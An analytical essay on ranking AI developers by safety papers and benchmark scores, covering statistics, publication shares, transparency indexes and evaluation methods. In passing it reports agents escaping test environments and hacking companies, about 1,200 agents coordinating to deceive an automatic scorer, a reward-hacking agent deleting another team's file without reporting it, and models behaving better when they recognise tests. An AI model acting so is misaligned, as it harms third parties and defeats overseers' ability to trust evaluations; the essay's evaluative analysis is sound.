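If Anthropic and Google DeepMind had the same underlying rate, they would still end up at least six papers apart more than half the time. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is about two standard errors, and a gap that large would happen by chance about one time in twenty. Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI is about one and a half standard errors.

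A standard error may not be meaningful here, because the institute tried to list every qualifying paper instead of drawing a sample. If the list is right, Anthropic published six more papers than Google DeepMind, and that difference needs no statistical test. Chance matters when somebody uses the list to infer something else, such as which company generally produces more safety research or which will publish more next year. For those inferences, the 46 papers are one result of a process that could have gone differently. An experiment might have failed, or a paper might have come out in June 2026 and missed the cutoff.

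The Poisson assumption is also rough. Papers often come in groups, as when one project leads to two. If every paper came in a pair, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would be 1.5 standard errors instead of 2.1. But a team with a stable budget may publish more regularly than the Poisson model implies, which would make the same lead more convincing.

Single-year counts require even more caution. Anthropic's 20 papers in 2025, against nine each for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also amount to a lead of about two standard errors. But three pairs of companies over four periods make twelve comparisons, so a gap of that size in at least one of them would not be surprising.

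The gap between the leading three developers and the rest is much less likely to be due to chance. OpenAI's 28 papers and Meta's nine are about three standard errors apart. A developer that averaged three qualifying papers over such a period would have only a 5% chance of publishing none, so the four developers with no papers probably publish qualifying work at very low rates.

These calculations account only for chance variation in the number of papers published. Like the stability intervals in the Leiden Ranking, they don't account for the choice of method, and a different definition of safety could easily change whether more than six papers are counted.

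### Are developers similar enough to compare?

The best reply to the composition argument is that AI developers resemble one another far more than universities do. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all train large language models, and their safety researchers work in one branch of computer science, so their counts don't combine fields as different as mathematics and genetics.

In the two-developer example, a twofold difference between topics in papers per researcher, together with very different mixes, put one developer 31% ahead of the other. Differences in topic could therefore plausibly explain Anthropic's 15% lead over Google DeepMind in the Future of Life Institute's count. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is 64%. To produce that lead with the same two mixes and equal numbers of researchers, one topic would have to yield about four times as many papers per researcher as the other. This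 is possible, since Italian chemists outpublish Italian mathematicians by about that much, but it seems a lot for such closely related topics.

Counting within one topic avoids most of the problem. If Anthropic publishes more on interpretability than OpenAI does, OpenAI's interest in other topics can't explain the difference. Counting this way also avoids much of the dispute over what safety is, because people who disagree about whether hallucination or fairness counts as safety can usually agree that a paper is about interpretability.

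Counting within one topic leaves even fewer papers to compare. Interpretability has one of the most lopsided results in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, but Anthropic's 12 papers and the other two companies' combined five are only 1.7 standard errors apart, even without Conmy's additions. Such a count also doesn't correct for company size, the value of each paper or the rule for counting joint work.

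The reply answers most of Leydesdorff's original point. Topic mix is probably a smaller problem for developers than field mix is for universities, except in rankings by share or by conference papers alone. Topic mix could still determine whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind ranks higher, but so could luck or a slightly different definition of safety.

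## What happens when developers publish different shares of their work?

Publishing helps university researchers get jobs, promotions and grants, and their universities rarely have a reason to stop them. Researchers at a company may want to publish just as much, but the company pays for the work and decides what to release. A count of a developer's papers therefore includes only the work the company chose to release.

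### Research done and research published

A developer's publication share is the fraction of its completed safety research that it makes public. If each study would make one paper, then

published output = research done × publication share.

Suppose developer A completes 100 safety studies and publishes 20% of them, while developer B completes 40 and publishes 60%. B ranks first with 24 papers to A's 20, although A completed two and a half times as many studies.

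The same reasoning applies to the real counts. The Future of Life Institute found 46 pieces of safety research from Anthropic and 28 from OpenAI. If *a* is Anthropic's publication share and *o* is OpenAI's, the companies completed 46/*a* and 28/*o* studies. Anthropic did more research only if

46/*a* > 28/*o*, or *o*/*a* > 28/46 ≈ 0.61.

Anthropic completed more studies than OpenAI only if OpenAI's publication share is more than 61% of Anthropic's. For example, if Anthropic published 80% of its studies, it completed about 58, and OpenAI completed more than that if it published less than about 49% of its own. Google DeepMind, with 40 papers, is closer to Anthropic, so it completed more studies than Anthropic if its share was below 87% of Anthropic's.

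Nobody outside these companies knows what share of their safety research they publish. A developer's paper count is only a minimum for how much research it has done, and a developer with no papers could have done a great deal.

Field normalisation can't show what share of its research each developer publishes, because it only compares published papers with each other. Comparing developers one topic at a time doesn't solve this problem either. If one company publishes 80% of its interpretability research and another publishes 40%, a count of interpretability papers will still understate the second company's research by a factor of two relative to the first.

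Changes over time are just as ambiguous. A developer that completes 40 studies every year and raises the share it publishes from 25% to 50% will go from 10 papers a year to 20. The jump in Anthropic's count in 2025 could reflect more research, more openness or both.

### Company researchers in the G7

Scientometricians ran into this problem when comparing nations. In *Measuring Science*, Abramo and D'Angelo divided each G7 country's papers, mostly from 2003, by its number of researchers, as David King had done. Italy came first by a wide margin, with twice as many papers per researcher as France or Germany and more than two and a half times as many as the United States.

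They did not believe it. Public researchers publish far more than company researchers, and Italy had an unusually high proportion of public researchers.

| Country | Papers per researcher | Public researchers as % of all researchers | Estimated papers per public researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.49 | 59 | 0.82 |
| United Kingdom | 0.36 | 40 | 0.86 |
| France | 0.25 | 45 | 0.51 |
| Germany | 0.24 | 40 | 0.55 |
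| Canada | 0.21 | 38 | 0.52 |
| United States | 0.18 | 19 | 0.81 |
| Japan | 0.11 | 31 | 0.32 |

To get the last column, Abramo and D'Angelo used the authors' affiliations on Italian papers to separate companies from public organisations, then calculated the average number of papers per company researcher in Italy. They assumed that company researchers in every other country published at the same rate, subtracted the estimated number of company papers from each country's total, and divided the rest by its number of public researchers. Italy fell just behind the United Kingdom, and the United States rose from sixth of the seven countries to third, almost level with Italy.

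The result depends heavily on the assumption about company researchers. The table implies that they published only about 0.03 papers a year each. If the American rate were 0.06, the estimate for American public researchers would drop from 0.81 to about 0.69, because companies employed 81% of the country's researchers. Doubling the Italian rate would lower Italy's figure only to about 0.79.

Abramo and D'Angelo concluded that "next to nothing, or nothing at all" emerges about private research from such data. They put private research at 70% of all research in Britain and Germany, and at a higher share in the United States and Japan. They suggested that such rankings should refer to a nation's "public scientific potential" rather than its scientific wealth.

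A ranking of AI developers covers only private research. An analyst can't use the Italian correction for it, because that correction treats every company researcher as equally likely to publish. The analyst would need to know how that likelihood differs between companies.

### How much AI companies publish

Many AI companies publish almost no research. John Ioannidis, who studies scientific practice at Stanford University, and his colleagues searched for papers from all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued at over $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper or preprint only if its first or corresponding author was a company researcher. More than half of the companies had no such paper, according to 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a report for the newspaper *China Science Daily*.

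OpenAI received nearly 40% of all citations in the dataset, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. This shows how few people can be behind a company's scientific reputation. The study can't be used to estimate what share of their safety work companies publish, because it covers all their scientific papers, not just safety research, and leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where a good deal of safety work appears.

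Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, told the newspaper that a drug company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, whereas an AI company often gains little by disclosing a technical advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cited Google's 2017 paper on the architecture behind today's language models. Google patented parts of the technology, but Abdalla said nobody paid Google for it.

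This argument applies less to safety research, and developers' stated policies have reflected that. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, but also expected sharing safety research to become more important. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. Safety papers are therefore probably easier to release than most. But neither company committed to publishing a particular share of its safety research, and the boundary between safety and capability work is blurred enough that a cautious reviewer could often justify withholding a safety paper.

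Google DeepMind reportedly became stricter about publishing research in 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises a Financial Times investigation based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists. They described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy, which they thought were meant to protect the company's lead in AI. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which draws on the same investigation, adds that managers sometimes held papers back for up to six months and blocked others. The papers at risk included those that revealed sensitive information about Gemini, Google's family of AI models, or showed it in a bad light.

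The two articles are a single piece of evidence because both depend on the Financial Times and its sources. The Future of Life Institute's counts also don't show a collapse in Google DeepMind's safety papers. The restrictions may have mainly affected other kinds of research, or safety research may have grown enough to hide their effect.

Even a six-month delay can change a ranking, because a paper finished in January 2026 would then miss the institute's cutoff.

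### Which papers go missing

The reports about Gemini suggest that companies' published papers are not a fair sample of their research, because whether a paper came out could depend on its findings. Withholding papers at random would at least leave a fair sample.

Suppose two developers each complete 50 studies of their own models, and both publish 90% of the studies with reassuring results and 20% of those with unflattering ones. At the first developer, 40 studies are reassuring and 10 are unflattering, so it publishes 36 + 2 = 38 papers. At the second, 20 are reassuring and 30 are unflattering, so it publishes 18 + 6 = 24. The first publishes 58% more papers because its models did better in its own tests, although both developers did the same amount of research and followed the same policy.

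Readers of the papers would also get too favourable an impression of both developers. Unflattering results make up 60% of the second developer's studies but only 25% of its papers.

These rates are invented, and developers do sometimes disclose embarrassing things. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many university researchers are selective too, and never write up experiments that found nothing. But universities don't usually have products whose sales might suffer from a researcher's paper.

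### Control over what staff and outsiders can share

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models publish, because they were worried about trade secrets. If they succeed, the share of independent research on a developer's models that gets published will also depend partly on the developer.

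A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned a similar boundary. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI first said that they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). About a week later, it called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not give more specific reasons.

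The researchers give a different account. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers say in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three of them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

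The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and neither side has described a case in which OpenAI blocked a safety paper. METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August. The three researchers fear that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, have discouraged open disagreement about safety. If their former colleagues become more careful about what they share, that could indirectly lower OpenAI's publication share without any change to its written policy.

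### Profit, misuse and having nothing to publish

A company may keep research private to protect its profits, as Google DeepMind reportedly did, or because publishing it would help people cause harm. It may also have no research to publish. All three cases add nothing to the company's publication count, but they reflect very differently on the company.

Developers may withhold research to prevent misuse. On 5 December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

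This work resembles the research on dangerous capabilities that the Future of Life Institute counts, because the companies test their models' cryptographic abilities partly to learn what the models can do before release. A paper that explained the methods in full might have added one to each company's total, but the companies had a good reason to keep the methods private.

Other sciences have faced the same choice. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* describes how, in 2012, the journal *Nature* considered removing parts of a paper on how avian flu could spread between mammals, because of biosecurity concerns. It adds that finding the right people to deal with a dangerous technology is hard without announcing that the technology exists, and that the announcement may itself be dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their technology without naming the vulnerable algorithms.

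A ranking could reasonably mark a developer down for hiding useful safety methods from competitors, but not for hiding instructions for an attack. Outsiders often can't tell which the developer did. A paper on how to break a model's safeguards could help attackers and also embarrass the company that trained the model. Managers could sincerely worry about both, but a company worried only about embarrassment could still cite the risk of attacks as its reason for not publishing.

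Many of the developers with few or no papers probably had no safety research to publish. For example, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. This finding is stronger evidence that xAI does little safety research than its count of zero papers is, because the reviewers looked at the company's staff and practices as well as its publications.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

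*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about themselves and their main models. Its 100 indicators, each worth one point, cover topics such as training data, computing power, risk tests and how people use the models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

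The fall overstates how much companies changed. According to the summary page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy. They also added DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney, which all scored below the average. Without those four companies, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so roughly half of the apparent fall is another composition effect, this time from the mix of companies rather than fields.

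Some of the decline seems real. Of the nine companies the index covered in both years, seven scored lower in 2025. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while OpenAI lost 14 points and Anthropic five. Stricter indicators could explain the smaller losses, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave figures for its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

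The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers had to compile the reports for Anthropic and Mistral themselves. A low score can therefore mean either that a company decided to keep information secret or that it didn't make the effort to present it.

None of the index's 100 points measures the fraction of its safety research that a company publishes, so the index offers only a hint about how Anthropic and OpenAI compare. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed enough to satisfy all but two of the indicators that OpenAI satisfied, and some that OpenAI didn't. The two exceptions were about rewards for people who report flaws and how long the company keeps users' data. The Future of Life Institute likewise gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and OpenAI a B−.

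If Anthropic is similarly open about its research, it publishes a larger share of its work than OpenAI does, and its lead of 46 papers to 28 overstates its lead in research done. It is unknown whether the difference in share is large enough that OpenAI did more research. The inference is also weak, because a developer can be open in one area but not in others. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, let anyone download their main models' weights, but all three scored below the index's average.

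### What the law makes developers disclose

Voluntary promises haven't made disclosure consistent. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to publicly report their models' capabilities and risk assessments. Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and published a simplified six-page one three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

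Governments have since made some disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of those risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but need not publish either. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if they describe and justify the redactions.

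New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it also requires published frameworks and reports on new models. Developers will have 72 hours to tell the state about a safety incident.

Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories document their models and give this information to businesses that build on them and, on request, to regulators. Those with the most advanced models also give regulators a safety framework and a report on each model's risks. They only have to publish summaries of these documents, and only if doing so is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

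The three rules require companies to report how they manage risk and what they found when they tested particular models, but not to publish their safety research. A company can keep a new interpretability method or a failed attempt at scalable oversight private unless it bears on one of those reports. The Future of Life Institute doesn't count model cards as research, so most of what these rules make public would not add to a developer's total.

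The rules should still make it easier to compare how developers test their models. They might also affect the count indirectly, since a company that has to summarise a test result publicly has one less reason to keep the full study secret.

### Publishing as a contribution

All of this assumes that a ranking should measure how much safety research each developer does. If it instead measures how much each developer contributes to the public, differences in publication share don't introduce error. In the opening example, developer B published 24 papers and developer A published 20. If the papers are equally useful, B contributed more to the public, even though A also did 80 studies that it didn't publish.

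A published safety method is close to what economists call a public good, meaning something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can easily be kept from using. A method for detecting when a model lies might help one company if it stays secret, but after publication every developer can use it, including those that do no safety research. University researchers can also check whether it works. Stanford HAI makes a similar case for company information generally, and calls sharing it "an essential public good".

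Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, argues that research on security and flaws in machine learning should be "open by default". He wrote this in *Career Update*, the post announcing his move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. He thinks researchers still have much to learn and limited time, so they need to learn from one another. "By default" leaves room for exceptions, and the cryptographic findings look like a good candidate for one.

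Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, made a related complaint about Google DeepMind's reported restrictions. The Next Web quotes her doubting that DeepMind would now release a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily. AlphaFold isn't safety research, but her point applies to safety research too, because researchers can't build on work they never see.

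Some people doubt that more publication is better. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told *China Science Daily* that AI research may speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems, whether companies publish it or keep it secret. This objection applies less to safety research than to capability research, but it still applies to some of it, since work such as training with human feedback serves both purposes.

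Papers are also only one way to contribute. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argues, in the same article, that releasing enough code, data or model weights for others to verify and build on a company's results matters more than whether the company publishes in journals or on blogs. By that standard, counting papers overstates the value of one that describes an experiment on a secret model and includes no code.

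A count of papers is therefore a defensible but rough measure of what a developer gives the public, and a much poorer measure of how much safety research it does. Private research can also benefit the public. If a developer uses an unpublished method to make its model safer, everybody who uses that model benefits. Anthropic and OpenAI probably did more for the public by taking their cryptographic findings to the government than they would have by publishing them, but a count of papers leaves out that contribution.

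## Does ranking developers by safety benchmark scores avoid these problems?

Outside testers can run the same safety benchmark on every released model, so the comparison doesn't depend on how much of its safety research each developer publishes. It also doesn't require anyone to decide which company gets credit for a joint paper.

Testing on this scale is fairly new. In November 2024, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* noted that safety benchmarks existed for some risks, but that nothing ensured anyone ran the major models on them. Several groups now each test dozens of models.

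A benchmark score applies to a single model, and most developers offer several models at once. Anyone ranking the companies still has to decide which models to use and how to combine their scores.

### Four rankings

Stanford CRFM's HELM Safety table averages the results of five benchmarks. One, HarmBench, has 400 harmful requests that a model should refuse. Another, SimpleSafetyTests, has 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as violence and self-harm. A third, XSTest, pairs harmless questions that sound dangerous with unsafe ones that look similar, so a model loses points for refusing the harmless questions as well as for answering the unsafe ones.

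Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, *HarmBench* and *SimpleSafetyTests* list results for 81 models and mark all three benchmarks as saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the top that they barely distinguish the models. The way HELM runs HarmBench may have contributed to this. The original version used 16 attack methods to disguise its requests, whereas HELM makes them directly, so they are easier to recognise and refuse. Two tables can therefore both report a "HarmBench score" but measure different things.

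The CAIS Risk Index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. CAIS ranks the same models' text and image abilities on separate leaderboards, so high scores on those can't offset dangerous behaviour in the Risk Index.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 with 56 models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. It covers harms that almost everybody condemns, including cyberattacks, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias, manipulation and political preference because the right response to them is a matter of judgement.

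Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, but runs open-weight models (those anyone can download) on its own computers without any safety filters. This realistically reflects what a determined wrongdoer could do, since people who download a model can leave the filters off. But the index therefore partly compares one company's full product, including any safety filters, with another company's model alone.

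The fourth ranking, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, focuses more on how models behave as agents. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, writes the benchmarks itself and keeps them private so that they stay out of models' training data. The tracker gives separate results for each benchmark.

One of these benchmarks measures reward hacking, where an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies whatever is scoring it without doing the job properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table gives results for nine of the 20 models tested.

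| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

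The margins of error are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank near the top is uncertain, but it could not plausibly rank next to Grok 4.7.

### From models to developers

Ranking each developer by its best model in the table puts OpenAI first, Anthropic second and Google DeepMind third. But Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated less often than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, so this ranking would mislead a customer choosing between those two models.

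Averaging scores across a developer's models creates another composition effect. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash average 35.4%, and withdrawing Gemini 3.8 Flash would cut that to 8.0% without any change to Gemini 4 Neon. Unlike closing the mathematics department, this would bring a real benefit if users moved to the better model, because their agents would cheat less. An average weighted by usage would account for this, but outsiders would need usage figures from the developers to calculate it.

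The order also depends on the benchmark. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had an attack success rate of 94.3%. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, says in the headline that open models fared worst. But on reward hacking, the two worst results came from closed models, and the four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

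### How the weights can decide the order

A composite score hides these differences, much as a university's average hides the difference between its geneticists and its mathematicians. The clearest case is refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, because a model can often get better at one by getting worse at the other. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on a test containing only harmful requests. Artificial Analysis therefore combines the two rates in a mean weighted toward refusals.

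Take an ordinary weighted average, where *w* is the weight on refusing harmful requests:

score = *w* × (harmful requests refused) + (1 − *w*) × (harmless requests answered).

Model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones. Model B refuses 90% and answers 96%. With equal weights, B wins:

A: 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 80 = 89

B: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 96 = 93.

With three-quarters of the weight on refusals, A wins:

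A: 0.75 × 98 + 0.25 × 80 = 93.5

B: 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 96 = 91.5.

They tie when *w* is two-thirds. Neither model has changed, and neither set of weights is a mistake.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests that sound dangerous, only 100 are harmful. Model A answers 2 of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 1,980 of the harmless ones. Model B answers 10 and wrongly refuses 396. Choosing A over B prevents eight harmful answers but adds 1,584 unnecessary refusals, or 198 for each harmful answer prevented. Those refusals are well justified if the harmful answers would help somebody build a weapon, but not if they would help somebody pick the lock on a garden shed. The choice also depends on how many requests are harmful in actual use, which a benchmark with a fixed set of questions doesn't show.

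Equal weights do not give every test equal influence, either. If models score between 96% and 99% on one test and between 40% and 80% on another, the first can shift a model's average of the two by at most 1.5 points and the second by up to 20. A saturated test therefore has very little effect on the ranking.

Averaging whatever results are available can also mislead. Gray Swan's front page shows three results for each new model, but not always from the same three tests. Gray Swan doesn't average them, but a hurried reader might. Gemini 4 Neon's results (chemical misuse, biological misuse and reward hacking) average 6.6%. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's results (reward hacking, sycophancy and manipulative design) average 22.1%, more than three times as much. On reward hacking, the one test in both sets, Hydrogen's result is only 2.3 times Neon's.

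There is some evidence that heterogeneity matters less than all this suggests. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) evaluates 24 leading models in several categories of alignment and finds that models that do well in one category tend to do well in the others. Its factor analysis supports a single underlying trait, comparable to general intelligence in psychology. If there is such a trait, most reasonable ways of weighting the categories would produce roughly the same ranking.

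*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025), a paper from a company that sells such evaluations, found that models' mean scores across ten domains ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. Even the best models had gaps in particular categories. Sensible changes to how the domains are weighted are unlikely to reverse the order of the highest and lowest scorers, but the weights matter for models with similar scores, which are usually the ones people argue about.

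Someone also has to decide what goes into the composite. Artificial Analysis chose its harms with the help of industry partners, including Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. This doesn't show that the results are biased, but the testers are less separate from the developers than rankers are from universities when a ranking is compiled from a citation database.

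### Safety scores and general capability

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond a model's capability. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, gave each of dozens of models a capability score that combined its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They chose the combination that captured the most variation between models, about three-quarters of it. They then calculated the correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more capable of two models always did better on the benchmark.

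Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with model capability. A developer could therefore raise its score just by building a bigger model, then present the gain as progress on safety. This is the practice the paper's title refers to. The correlation was different for other benchmarks. It was close to −0.9 on a test where the safe result was to know little about making weapons, meaning that more capable models did much worse.

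A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions, for example, is more truthful whatever the cause. But such a benchmark is a poor basis for ranking developers on safety, because the company with the most computing power could come first without doing any safety work. The correlation also doesn't prove that capability caused the higher scores, since the companies that build the most capable models may also put the most effort into making them safe.

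Those models are now very old, and results from later tests are mixed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026 and found very uneven safeguards. It calls these results "a floor, not a clean bill of health". All four were among the most capable models available, so capability alone is unlikely to explain the differences. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than Claude Opus 5 on reward hacking, but a newer model usually has both more capability and more recent safety training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The single trait in *Pressure Reveals Character* has the same ambiguity.

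Artificial Analysis now plots its safety scores against its measure of intelligence, so readers can check how closely the two are related. Doing this is sensible for anyone who publishes such a ranking.

### When a model knows it is being tested

A safety benchmark score can be misleading if a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. According to ARI's *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly stated that it was being tested in 58% of Apollo's scenarios, compared with 22% for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.1.

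Noticing a test is a problem because it can change how a model behaves. Apollo and OpenAI found this when they trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to act covertly against their instructions. The training cut covert behaviour in tests by a factor of about 30, but ARI notes that some of that improvement may have come from the models' awareness of being tested. The study also found causal evidence that the models acted covertly less often when their reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more often when it treated the situation as real.

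Apollo's two percentages can show how much this might distort a ranking. Say that both Claude models misbehaved in 10% of situations they took to be real and 1% of those they recognised as tests, and that they recognised a test only when they said so. (The 10% and 1% are invented.) Their measured rates would be

Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0.58 × 1% + 0.42 × 10% ≈ 4.8%

Claude Opus 4.1: 0.22 × 1% + 0.78 × 10% ≈ 8.0%.

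Claude Sonnet 4.5 would look much safer than the other model even though the two behaved identically in real use. The actual distortion could be larger, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Keeping test questions private, as Gray Swan does, stops models from memorising them but doesn't stop a model from detecting that a scenario looks artificial. The problem is probably worst for tests of agents, because those tests depend on an invented situation being convincing. By contrast, a blunt request for help with a crime looks much the same in a test as in real life, so a model that refuses it in a test will probably refuse it in real life too.

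### What the scores leave out

Outsiders can usually test a model only after its developer has released it, yet some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened before release. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic models also escaped internal testing and hacked companies. Faisal writes that in OpenAI's case, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test. Less than five months later, OpenAI had the lowest reward-hacking rate in Gray Swan's table. These facts don't conflict, since they concern different models, but someone who saw only the table would not know about the incident.

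Scores also show little about how a company works, such as whether it monitors the models its own staff use or would delay a launch over a bad result. This is one reason the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) uses benchmarks for only some of its indicators.

A benchmark score therefore measures how a released model behaves under test, while a publication count measures how much research a company has shared with everyone else. The two measures can rank developers differently. OpenAI has fewer papers than Google DeepMind in the Future of Life Institute's count, but its models cheated far less often in Gray Swan's test. The measures agree on xAI, which has no qualifying papers and whose model Grok 4.7 came second to last in the test.

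Ranking developers by benchmark scores discourages them from publishing safety research, which a publication ranking rewards. If two developers' models both score 80 and one developer discovers a training method worth ten points, it can keep the method secret and lead by 90 to 80. If it publishes the method, its rival can catch up and they tie at 90. The public is better off with the tie because both models are safer, but the developer that made the discovery gives up first place.

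## What can safety publications legitimately show about a developer?

Scientometricians have long debated whether to fix university rankings or abandon them. Much of their advice also applies to lists of AI developers' safety papers, since these lists have similar weaknesses and companies could game them in similar ways.

### Guidelines for rankings

*International ranking systems for universities and institutions* (Ioannidis, Patsopoulos and colleagues, 2007) compared the two best-known world university rankings of the time, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the *Times Higher Education Supplement*. Only 133 universities were in the top 200 of both. Four of Shanghai's top 50 were missing from the other ranking's top 500, two of them because universities without undergraduates were ineligible.

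Ioannidis and colleagues also rated how well various criteria reflect excellence in research. They rated the number of articles "poor", citations per faculty member "good" and the opinions of other researchers "very good".

They concluded that "naïve lists" of institutions are misleading and "should be abandoned". They meant lists whose makers don't deal openly with problems such as size, differences between fields and credit for joint work, so the criticism might not apply to a careful list. But they would still rather evaluate individual scientists and teams, because an institution's average can misrepresent every one of its departments.

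*The Leiden Manifesto* (Hicks, Wouters and three colleagues, 2015) criticizes research evaluation for replacing judgement with data. Two of its ten principles are that numbers should support expert assessment and that the people being evaluated should be able to check the data. Such a check would have helped the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which learned only after publishing its count that it had missed several Google DeepMind papers.

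Two years later, Waltman, Wouters and van Eck (2017) gave more specific advice in *Ten rules for ranking universities*. The full version, CWTS's *Responsible use*, rejects the idea of a "best university", because people want different things from universities and nobody has a sensible way to weigh good teaching against weak research. CWTS therefore opposes composite scores. It also advises readers to look at the figures behind the ranks, since the university in 300th place in the Leiden Ranking had only 10% fewer highly cited papers than the one in 200th.

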